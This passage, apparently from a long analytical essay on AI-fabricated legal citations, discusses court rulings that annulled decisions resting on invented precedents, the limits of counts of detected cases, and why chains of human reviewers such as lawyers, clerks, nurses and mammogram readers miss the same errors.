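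The same two judges, Pamidighantam Sri Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, went further in Singh's case that July, declaring that a ruling which relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the inventions affected the outcome. They said that even "an iota" of such material in the decision-making is enough. They compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984.

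The case tested that rule because the appeal tribunal had a real reason to side with the bank. Under a genuine clause in the guarantee, a merger or similar change would not end it, which answered much of Singh's argument about the restructuring. The Supreme Court of India still cancelled both rulings and expressed no view on who should win. It told the first tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks, and ordered the parties to keep things as they were until then.

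The strict rule spares everyone from guessing what was in a judge's mind. It also gives judges a strong reason to look cases up, because one fake case will undo weeks of work. But the bank bore the consequences of an error that it says it did nothing to cause. Read literally, the rule would cancel a long and careful judgment over one false quotation on a side issue, and losing parties would have good reason to search rulings for one. The rule also treats fake material more harshly than ordinary misreadings of real cases, which can do just as much harm to the result.

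The Quebec Superior Court took a middle position in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home in Montreal claimed about $1,225,000 for beds it said it had kept available without pay. The public health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The contract then gave the home 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement, but the association representing it sent one in August 2024. An arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late after a half-day hearing.

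None of the authorities he cited supported his analysis. According to *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, by the Canadian law firm Gowling WLG, he cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that do not exist, and one real labour ruling that was irrelevant.

An arbitral award is much harder to overturn than a trial judge's order. The parties have agreed to accept the arbitrator's decision, so they cannot appeal, and a court can annul an award only on a short list of grounds, which does not include getting the law wrong. Justice Martin Sheehan also thought Jeanniot had got the main legal point right, and held that the 90-day limit was valid.

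Sheehan still annulled the award because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. People choose an arbitrator for their knowledge and judgement, and are entitled to that arbitrator's own reasons. An arbitrator may use researchers and translators or consult colleagues, but may not delegate the reasoning and writing. Sheehan inferred from the citations that Jeanniot had delegated both to an AI system.

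Using AI does not automatically undo an award in Quebec, and another law firm, Fasken, notes that courts should be slower to intervene if the use was minimal or concerned a secondary issue. A court may also keep an award if the breach could not reasonably have affected the outcome. Sheehan agreed about the time limit, so it is a little unclear why that exception did not save this award. Most likely, Sheehan was less concerned with whether the answer was right than with whether the arbitrator had worked it out himself. There was little sign that the arbitrator had, because the analysis contained no sound authority.

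The Quebec test seems better than either Indian approach, because it leaves a decision in place when a false citation was harmless but still cancels a decision that nobody really made. California's courts apply a similar test when they ask whether a judge materially relied on a fictional case. But the test works best on pure questions of law, which an appeal court can answer itself. Custody, credibility and many requests to reopen a case depend on a trial judge's discretion or view of the facts. If the reasons for such a decision are fictional, an appeal court can find real law that would have permitted the result, but it can't know whether a judge who had read that law would have reached the same result.

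## How many fabrications does nobody notice?

Nobody knows, because every published count of court cases includes only fabrications that someone caught. The invented *Twigg* decision was part of the California dog dispute for about a year before anyone objected to it, and no count could have included it during that time.

### What it takes to be counted

The largest count is Damien Charlotin's public database. It held 2,334 cases worldwide on November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes only decisions that address the use of AI "in more than a passing reference" and in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for cases where someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. He says the database does not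 track all fake citations in court filings, a group he calls "necessarily wider".

A fabrication becomes an entry in Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, the judge thinks it worth writing about, the decision becomes public, and Charlotin finds it through a tip or a search. Even a fabrication that somebody notices may go unrecorded because the lawyer withdraws the brief after a call from the other side, the parties settle, or the judge ignores the bad citation and decides the case on another ground. On a strict reading of the inclusion rule, even *H. C. v. Contreras* would not qualify, because the appeal judges did not mention AI.

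Charlotin counts decisions, so the 21 false quotations in *Noland* add one case to the total. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database in October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 of which Charlotin had marked as including a professional sanction.

The total has grown quickly. Willison (2025) reported 116 cases in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by the end of that December, and the total more than tripled in the next eleven months. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 for 2026 by early October. Some of this growth reflects better searching. Charlotin started only in April 2025 and now relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated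 extraction. Judges have probably become more alert too.

The newest figures seem to show a decline, but the recent quarters are probably incomplete. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he may be right. However, the four figures add up to 1,390, while the database grew by about 1,620 over the same months, so about 230 of the new entries were presumably older decisions that he found late. A similar number of late additions could erase the drop of 59 between the second and third quarters.

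The errors may also be getting harder to see. In *Fletcher*, Elrod noted a shift from invented cases to misquoted real ones. If that shift continues, the count of detected errors could fall while the total number of errors stays the same.

Lexis had flagged 889 decisions by June 2026 and Westlaw had flagged 797, but we can't use these lists to count unnoticed fabrications because they also depend on a court writing about the fabrication.

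Macintosh Zheng's *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (2026) has the same limit. He searched published Canadian decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot verify an authority. Between January 2024 and March 10, 2026, he found 111 decisions in which judges flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. Seven were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 54 of the 111 decisions, the court did not say which citations were false, so even the number of fabrications that Canadian courts caught is uncertain.

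Macintosh Zheng calls the larger problem a "detection gap". If a fabrication gets past the judge, opposing counsel and the parties, no judge will write the words Zheng searches for. He therefore treats his total as a minimum and says the maximum is unknown. He is developing a citation checker, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but his reasoning about the minimum is sound.

### Do small firms err more, or get caught more?

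People without lawyers account for most of the known cases. They make up 59% of the American entries in Vaquill's count and 78% of the Canadian decisions. Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the British incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that these figures do not show who errs more often.

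Self-represented litigants may well make more errors, since many cannot afford a research service and don't know that chatbots invent cases. But their errors are also easier to catch, because many face a lawyer with access to Westlaw and judges may read their papers with more suspicion. Lee begins his article with a quotation that urges "extreme caution" about authorities cited by a litigant in person, the British term for someone without a lawyer. A judge who follows that advice will find more fabrications in these litigants' filings than in lawyers' filings, even if the two are equally unreliable.

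The same difficulty affects comparisons among lawyers. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, covers 114 American cases involving lawyers from Charlotin's database, with court orders dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. Pfefferkorn read the orders to identify the lawyers at fault, then looked up the size of their firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

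Small firms would fill much of this list even if every lawyer erred at the same rate, because, as Pfefferkorn notes, small and solo practices dominate the American profession. To show that they err more, she would need to compare their share of the known cases with their share of all court filings, but her analysis doesn't give the second figure.

There are good reasons to think small firms do err more. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a draft, and may have limited access to research services, as Schwartz did in *Mata*. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and small support staffs.

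But small firms may also be caught more often. A solo lawyer who sues a company often faces a defence firm that bills by the hour and can charge for reading every case the lawyer cites. This might also explain some of the gap between plaintiffs and defendants. Large firms are better placed to correct an error before a judge writes about it, as Sullivan & Cromwell did after Boies Schiller's warning. A judge may also be slower to doubt a brief from a well-known firm.

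A firm's size and resources don't prevent the problem. According to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* (2026), the large firm Gordon Rees admitted in October to filing a brief full of AI hallucinations, was reprimanded in December over citations that did not support its claims, and faced a new accusation a few months later. Small firms plausibly have a higher error rate, but we can't tell from the 90% figure whether they do or how large the difference is.

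### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Dividing the known cases by all litigation likely understates how common fabrications are. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits and prosecutions in one docket database since January 2023, which gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that the real number is almost certainly higher, because the count includes only errors that someone caught. The denominator is also too broad, since many of those 40 million cases probably never involved a brief that cited case law.

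Rechecks of filings that courts have already criticised suggest that the court's list of errors is often incomplete. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas case from January 2026, the court did not determine whether a self-represented plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through a reference checker he had built, which flagged at least two. According to IT Brief Australia, the software company BriefCatch tested its own checker on the brief in *Fletcher* and reported that the tool caught every error in legal authority that the court had listed and seven more, including fabricated quotations.

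The judges may have noticed some of the extra errors without listing them, since a judge who has found enough to justify a fine has little reason to list the rest. Filevine, another software company, compared its tool's results with court orders on 68 flawed filings and found that the orders did not always list every defect. Without a complete list of errors, it could not calculate how many its tool had missed.

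Two reviewers who search the same documents independently can provide a better estimate. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If 60% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the lake's fish.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that opposing counsel finds 60 errors in a set of briefs. The court searches the same briefs without seeing counsel's list and finds 40, of which 24 are also on the list. Counsel caught 24 of the 40 errors the court found, or 60%. If counsel also caught 60% of all the errors in the briefs, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100.

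| Invented example | Court found it | Court missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing counsel found it | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Opposing counsel missed it | 16 | 24 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

Together the two reviewers found 76 different errors, which leaves an estimated 24 that neither of them found. (It is a coincidence that they also found 24 in common.)

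The calculation assumes that the court is no more likely to find an error because counsel found it. In practice, the court usually reads counsel's objections before it checks anything. Suppose the court still finds 40 errors, but counsel's brief leads it to 12 of them and it finds only 28 on its own. If 36 of the 40 are also on counsel's list, the estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 36, or about 67. Counsel and the court have found 64 different errors, so only about three seem to be missing, although the briefs still contain 100.

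Dependence can also arise when the reviewers never communicate, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the briefs contain 200 errors. Half are invented cases, of which counsel finds 60 and the court 40, with 24 in common. The other half are subtle misstatements of real cases, and neither reviewer finds any of them. The reviewers' results are the same as in the table, so the estimate is still 100 errors in total, which implies that they missed 24. They actually missed 124.

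If the court deliberately concentrated on passages that counsel had not discussed, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high. But courts seem to follow counsel's lead more often, so an estimate based on opposing counsel and the court is more likely to be too low.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many fabrications in court filings go unnoticed, and Charlotin's database could not easily supply one. Vaquill's list of what each entry records includes the court, the type of party, the AI tool and the penalty, but not who found the error. Comparing Charlotin's list with those of Lexis and Westlaw might show how many published decisions about fabrications all three missed, but none of the lists could include a fabrication that no court wrote about.

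### Auditing a random sample

To avoid counting only the fabrications that were caught, researchers could look up every citation in a random sample of filings or rulings, including ones nobody had complained about. No published study appears to have done this for a court system.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) probably comes closest to answering this question. It examined 12,842 federal complaints by people without lawyers, measured how strongly each showed stylistic signs of AI drafting, and set a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among later complaints that did not use a standard court form, 13.9% more exceeded the threshold than the earlier pattern would predict. These flagged complaints contained markedly more citations, but the study did not test whether the citations were real.

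His results do suggest one way fabrications could escape notice. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the flagged cases tended to end at earlier stages. If a judge dismisses a complaint because the court has no power to hear it, for example, nobody may need to look up the cases it cites.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated references. This estimate was possible because the audit covered papers that nobody had reported.

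For courts, an audit of rulings would be the most useful, since a fabrication in a ruling is one that everyone missed. It would also be easier than an audit of filings. Filevine limited its test to federal cases because state filings were harder to obtain, and even then it had to drop 26 of 103 cases because the documents were sealed, incomplete or impossible to find.

The sample would have to be large. If 1% of rulings contained a fabrication, a random sample of 300 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. Researchers would need around 1,500 rulings to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point.

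Auditors would also need a comparison group from before ChatGPT, because people made citation errors long before AI. Liu and colleagues found several such errors when they ran their checking software on older briefs to state supreme courts. Without that comparison, auditors would attribute ordinary typing mistakes and careless quotation to AI.

False alarms are the other danger. Suppose that the 1,500 rulings cite 20 cases each and that a program wrongly flags 1% of the genuine citations. It would raise about 300 false alarms, while only about 15 rulings contained a real fabrication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a study of AI survey papers, had a similar problem. Its first version reported a figure of 17%, which resulted from how the researchers had extracted and classified the references. When they checked the source files of 50 papers, they found that about 0.14% of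 the references were fabricated.

A court audit could begin with free software. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tools from the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener. But a person would have to look up every flagged citation in Westlaw or LexisNexis before counting it as false, and do a full cite check on the rest. Two people could do this separately on part of the sample, and the overlap between their findings would give a rough idea of how many errors the audit had missed.

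## Why do several reviewers catch less than their number suggests?

Suppose a supervising lawyer, opposing counsel and a law clerk each miss 10% of the false citations that reach them. If each reviewer's misses are independent of the others', opposing counsel would miss a tenth of what the supervisor missed, and the clerk would miss a tenth of the remainder. Only one in a thousand false citations (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would then reach the judge.

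Real chains of reviewers probably miss many more errors than independent reviewers would, because people tend to miss the same ones. This dependence also distorts capture-recapture estimates.

### What dependence does to the arithmetic

Safety engineers faced this problem in nuclear power plants, where one worker sets a valve and another confirms its position. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) gave analysts five formulas for the chance that a reviewer misses an error the previous reviewer has already missed. They wrote the handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the final version in 1983. In the formulas, N is the reviewer's miss rate when the earlier check has no influence.

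| Level of dependence | Chance that the next reviewer also misses | If N is 10% | Errors that pass three reviewers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 5 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 30 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Under high dependence the calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, so about 3% of errors get through, thirty times as many as with independent reviewers. The formula fits a reviewer who accepts the previous person's verdict half the time and checks independently the other half. Accepting the verdict always repeats the miss, while an independent check misses at the rate N, so the average is (1 + N)/2. The reviewer defers one time in twenty at the low level and one time in seven at the moderate level.

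Adding reviewers to such a chain reduces missed errors slowly. With high dependence and the same 10% miss rate, it would take nine reviewers to get down to one missed error in a thousand, the rate for three independent reviewers. Better reviewers also help less than one might expect. If all three cut their miss rates from 10% to 1%, with high dependence they would still miss about 2.6 errors per thousand, more than three independent reviewers with 10% miss rates.

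These miss rates are assumptions. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They kept the 10% from an earlier reactor safety study because they had found no reason to change it. In the industrial studies they drew on, inspectors caught from 30% to 90% of defects. Swain and Guttmann chose the levels of dependence partly because these gave believable answers.

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than forty years, although the handbook itself recommended revising them. Yang and Park made a first attempt at this with students starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates of dependence for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with 50% for the handbook's high level. Each estimate rests on only one or two students who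 failed both actions, and the same student performed both, so the results provide little evidence about one person checking another. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a court. The thirtyfold gap shows how much dependence could matter, but the true gap may be smaller or larger.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

The most obvious cause is that reviewers trust the person before them. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector watched certain parts being tightened. He was supposed to look up the right torque in his own instructions, then read the meter on the wrench over the assembler's shoulder. Instead he asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler pulled on the wrench while looking back at the inspector, and stopped when the inspector said OK. Neither man had made an independent check. An analyst who assumed the inspector caught 90%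 of errors would have underestimated the failure rate tenfold.

A checker who believes a colleague is reliable expects correct work and can overlook an obvious error. LoDuca's reading of the brief in *Mata* was a check of this kind. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibility. Two law clerks working for the same judge generally fit that description.

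They also mention the opposite case, in which one person's failure makes the next person more likely to succeed. Rivalry can have this effect, but they left the case out of their formulas because people in power plants normally cooperate. Courts rely on rivalry between opposing lawyers. If that rivalry worked as intended, three reviewers could do better than the independent calculation suggests. It did not work in *Noland* and *Landberg*, because the opposing lawyers could win without looking up the cited cases.

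Reviewers can also fail together without trusting each other if they work from the same bad information. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a customer who hands a tax preparer a false but believable record of expenses. Even if the preparer does every sum correctly, he has no way to discover the error. A second return filled in separately by the customer is a good check on the preparer's arithmetic, but it contains the same false expenses. Similarly, a clerk who writes a bench memo from the briefs alone has no way to discover a believable fabrication in them.

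The handbook also discusses someone rechecking their own tax return. Adding up a column in the opposite direction catches more slips than repeating the sum the same way, and waiting a day makes the second calculation nearly independent of the first. But an ambiguous instruction is likely to mislead the same reader again the next day. A well-phrased fabrication can likewise mislead several readers. A false statement of what a case decided seems right to anyone who knows what judges normally write if it is in the usual legal style and appears where such a statement belongs.

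Reviewers who lack access to the same database can also miss the same fabrication. If a self-represented litigant and a solo lawyer both search the same free archive for an obscure trial ruling and find nothing, the second search adds no information, and both may let the citation pass.

Some errors are also harder for every reviewer to catch. Suppose 875 of 1,000 errors are so obvious that every reviewer catches them, and each reviewer misses 80% of the 125 subtle ones. Each reviewer then misses 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. The first reviewer leaves 100 errors, the second leaves 80 of those, and the third leaves 64, or 6.4% of the total. That is more than double the figure for high dependence, even though no reviewer deferred to another. Keeping such reviewers apart would not help. They would need to check in a different way, for example by reading the cited opinion instead of judging whether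 the sentence sounds right.

### Diffusion of responsibility

When several people could act, each may feel less obliged to do so, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could also hear.

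The four other listeners were recordings. But if five real listeners had each acted independently at the 31% rate, the chance that at least one would help would be about 84%, no better than with a single listener. This shows how each person's lower effort can cancel the benefit of having more people, though it does not measure how clerks behave, since an emergency differs from a stack of briefs.

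In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem on hospital wards. Two nurses who check a dose together may each leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question what a senior one has prepared. Judges' chambers have a similar hierarchy, and an intern or new clerk who doubts a citation may have to raise it with the person who wrote the draft or the judge.

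A drafter may also take less care if someone else will read the work. Swain and Guttmann thought this rarely, if ever, made a check counterproductive, since the extra errors would have to outnumber those the checker caught. That is convincing if the checker catches 90% of errors, because the drafter would have to make ten times as many to cancel the gain. But a highly dependent checker catches only 45%, so about 80% more errors would cancel it. A lawyer who stops reading the cited cases because a partner, an opponent and a clerk will all see the brief could plausibly make that many more errors.

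### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered safety comes from *Human error: models and management* (2000), in which University of Manchester psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through. Reason called some holes active failures, such as a clerk skipping a citation. Others arise from latent conditions, weaknesses that may exist for years before they matter, such as a heavy caseload or a missing research subscription.

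The model helps counter the tendency to blame whoever handled the document last. If a false citation reaches a signed order, several people had a chance to stop it, and the way the office is run may explain why they didn't.

Reason's drawing gives no way to calculate how often the holes line up, though, and because the slices are separate, a reader could easily conclude that the holes have separate causes and that each new slice multiplies the protection, as in the calculation with three independent reviewers. In a court, one reviewer's failure often leads to the next. Opposing counsel's silence reassures the clerk, and a signed order looks vetted to everyone who reads it later. Reason's concept of latent conditions allows for this, because one condition can weaken several slices at once, but the drawing does not show it. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who based a method for classifying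 aviation accidents on Reason's work, complained in 2000 that he had never specified what the holes are.

The model also fits *H. C. v. Contreras* badly. Opposing counsel found the invented case and told the judge, so that slice had no hole, but the error still got into the ruling. A human reviewer can often only warn the next person, who then has to act to stop the error.

### Two people watching the same machine

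Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person helps when the errors come from a machine. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), people performed simulated flight tasks, alone or in two-person crews, with an automated aid that monitored the system for them. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem that the instruments showed, and sometimes recommended an action that the instruments contradicted.

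Crews were as likely as individuals to overlook problems the automated aid hadn't reported, and as likely to follow its wrong recommendations. They would have done much better if their members had checked independently. For example, if each person misses half of the problems, two people who each check every instrument independently should together miss only a quarter. Training people about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, made them less likely to follow bad recommendations but no better at noticing what the aid had left out. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported similar results for professional airline crews in 2001.

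Both crew members in the experiment could have checked the aid's output against the correct information in front of them, just as two lawyers can look up the cases in an AI draft. But pilots have to react within a short time, while a lawyer can usually set a citation aside and come back to it. That should make it easier for a second lawyer to catch errors the first one missed, provided the second lawyer opens the case.

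### Nurses who check each other's doses

Hospitals have more evidence on double-checking than courts do, because many require two nurses to verify high-risk drugs. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something that may influence the second, such as "this is 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

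Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. They noted how each dose was checked, and a reviewer who did not know how the checks were done compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

| Doses | Number | What the nurses did | Odds of an error with a double-check |
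|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 3,563 | 36 independent checks, 3,296 primed, 231 incomplete or missing | 11% lower, but not statistically significant |
| Double-check optional | 1,577 | 416 double-checks | 29% lower |

Almost every required check took place, but only 1% were independent. The required checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses, and had no clear benefit. But only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer errors to a fifth more. The 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independence would have helped.

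The optional checks are harder to interpret. Nurses may check more attentively when they choose to, or the nurses who ask for optional checks may be more careful in general. Either would lead to fewer errors, and the study could not separate the two because nobody assigned the checks at random.

Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found insufficient evidence that two checkers prevent more errors or harm than one. Nurses carried out 52% to 97% of the double-checks, depending on the study, and only three studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. As PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out, six of the 13 studies measured only whether nurses did the checks, so they could not show whether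 the checks worked.

One of the better studies did find a benefit from double checks. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulation and randomly assigned pairs of nurses to single or double checks. Single checks caught a wrong vial 54% of the time, and double checks caught it every time. For a dose miscalculated from the patient's weight, detection rose from 9% to 33%. The experiment involved only 43 pairs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but most pairs using a double check still missed the dosing error.

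Newer studies are also mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses where staff double-checked. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, about the same share of units with lower and higher error rates had a second doctor check only high-risk prescriptions. Neither study assigned the checks at random, and units with many errors may introduce double-checking in response.

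Staff may also not do the check that the policy describes. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or shorten double-checks because of interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Some skip the check when they feel confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy. The sign-off records that two people took part, but not whether the second did any checking of their own. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff typically dealt correctly with six of eight planted problems but carried out only one of the seven steps in the double-check.

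### Mammograms with two readers

Breast screening offers stronger evidence that a second reader can help. In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms and record whether she should come back for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel arbitrates.

Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018) analysed a year of screening for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Of the 7,055 cancers detected, 627 (8.9%) were flagged only by the second reader. The second reader also reduced unnecessary recalls, because arbitration overruled many of the first reader's decisions. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, while the full process recalled 4.08%.

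These results do not show that the readers' misses were independent. To test that, the researchers would also need to know how many cancers both readers missed, which a count of detected cancers does not include. The cancers only the second reader found were on average smaller and less aggressive, so the 8.9% may overstate the medical benefit.

Some English breast screening centres let the second reader of a mammogram see the first reader's decision, and others hide it. Jennifer Cooper and colleagues (2022) compared the two groups using data on about 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman for tests, the second was more likely to agree if the decision was visible. At centres that hid it, fewer women came back for tests, and a slightly larger share of those who did had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). They found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected,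 and the centres may have differed in other ways.

So second readers follow first readers when they can, but no one has proven that hiding the first decision finds more cancers. This influence may do more harm in court. A radiologist who sees the first decision and follows it may send a healthy woman for tests, which will then correct the mistake. In a review chain, the next person usually sees that nobody has objected, and following that lead means letting the citation through.

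### When a second check helps

A second mammogram reader looks at the same images as the first, must commit to a verdict, and can trigger arbitration by disagreeing. In a court's review chain, by contrast, most people by default read the sentence that cites a case without opening the case and record no verdict on individual citations, and a lawyer's objection may get no response.

Swain and Guttmann assumed that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of check. They set it at 20% for routine monitoring without written instructions and 10% with them. They set it at 5% for a special check that breaks the routine, such as a supervisor watching a novice, and 1% for a check in which the person takes a measurement. These figures are also judgements, but their order is plausible. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases and caught the fabrications that LoDuca had missed when he read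 through the filing.

Swain and Guttmann assumed that repeated checks add little. In a factory experiment they cite, the first inspection of some electronics found 45% of the defects, and the second and third each found about another 15%. The three inspections together found roughly 75%, whereas three independent inspectors with the same skill would have found 83%. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. In ordinary work, Swain and Guttmann expected later checkers to see the task as make-work, so they advised analysts to assume no benefit from having more than two people check a routine task.

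Catching invented cases depends mostly on whether anyone looks up the citations. One person who checks every citation on Westlaw should find nearly all the invented cases, and a second person who repeats the search will find few more. If nobody searches, a fourth or fifth reader of the brief adds very little.

A second genuine check helps more when the case is real but the brief misrepresents it. The first checker has to decide whether the opinion supports a claim, and even a careful person can get that wrong, especially after reading the brief's version first. A second checker who knows the area of law and reads the opinion before the brief's account of it could catch the mistake. But if the second checker starts from the first one's note that the case "supports the proposition", the check is primed, like almost all of the required checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed.

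## What do overload and rarity do to a careful reviewer?

A reviewer who intends to check every citation may still miss false ones, either because there is too little time or because false citations are so rare that checking starts to seem pointless. Reviewers in courts face both problems, and they may also trust a draft more than they should when a machine wrote it.

### How long a full cite check takes

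A contested motion usually produces three briefs: the motion, the opposition and a reply. Suppose each brief cites 30 cases and a clerk spends five minutes on each citation, enough to find the case, confirm its name and court, and search for a quotation. Checking all 90 would take seven and a half hours.

These numbers are assumptions. Short briefs cite fewer cases (Lynch's appeal brief in *Shahid* cited 15), and opposing briefs often cite some of the same ones. The total also depends heavily on how thorough the check is.

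| What the clerk does | Assumed time per citation | Time for 90 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the case exists | 1 minute | 1.5 hours |
| Also confirms the details and any quotation | 5 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Also reads enough to judge whether the case supports the claim | 15 minutes | 22.5 hours |

U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) shows how little time federal trial judges have for careful review. In the year to June 30, 2026, their courts received 678 filings per judgeship, up from 571 the year before but slightly below the 694 received in 2021. The total included 530 civil cases, 110 felony defendants and 38 hearings about people on supervised release. At the end of June 2026, each judgeship had 847 cases pending.

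A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has just under three hours for each filing, including time for hearings, trials, reading and writing. Two law clerks working the same hours raise the total for chambers to almost nine hours per filing. The five-minute check of a single motion would use about 85% of that total.

This comparison overstates the problem, because many cases end before anyone files a contested motion. If one filing in five led to a motion of this size, chambers would have about 136 to check each year. The five-minute check would then take 1,020 hours, or half of one clerk's year, which is a lot of time but possible. The fifteen-minute check would take 3,060 hours and leave the two clerks with less than a quarter of their time for everything else, including drafting the rulings.

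Workloads also vary widely between courts. The Western District of New York received 1,017 filings per judgeship and Maine received 293, so a judge in Maine has more than three times as long for each filing. Vacancies add less to workloads than they used to. In the year to June 2026 they were equivalent to about 22 of the 677 judgeships standing empty all year, down from 65 in 2021, although Bloomberg Government described a continuing shortage of federal judges in December 2025. Semi-retired judges and magistrate judges also take on some of the work.

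State courts handle most American litigation, and many state trial judges share a law clerk or have none. Those judges would have to do the checking themselves or go without it.

Finding a false citation creates still more work for a judge. In April 2025, Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote that he had "no choice but to survey the case law regarding attorney misconduct" after finding that five cases in a plaintiff's motion did not exist. The motion concerned routine civil procedure. A busy judge who suspects a citation therefore has some reason to ignore it and decide the motion on other grounds.

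Liu and colleagues list three cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for filing AI-generated citations without checking them properly.

### More citations, and less familiar ones

AI is giving reviewers more to check. In Liu and colleagues' test of ChatGPT models, the newer ones put more citations in each document. In the arithmetic above, which allows five minutes per citation, a rise from 30 to 40 citations per brief would add two and a half hours to the check of a motion, even if every added citation were genuine.

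The researchers also counted how often other decisions had cited each case. The GPT-3.5 models mostly used landmarks, with a median of more than 500 citations. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105. Less famous cases can support an argument better because they may be closer to the facts of the dispute, but they are harder to check from memory. An experienced lawyer may notice at once that a brief has misdescribed a landmark, and may be suspicious of a supposedly important case she has never heard of. But if half the genuine cases in a brief are also new to her, she can no longer treat unfamiliarity as a warning sign.

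AI may also increase the number of filings. Chang (2026), cited by Liu and colleagues, argues that law has its own version of the Jevons paradox, the idea that more efficient steam engines would lead people to burn more coal. If drafting becomes cheaper, people will probably file more, and the number of citations to check could grow even while the error rate falls. Federal civil filings per judgeship rose from 425 to 530 in the latest year, but the figures do not show whether AI contributed. Prisoner petitions made up 106,497 of the 359,059 civil filings.

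### Why people miss rare things

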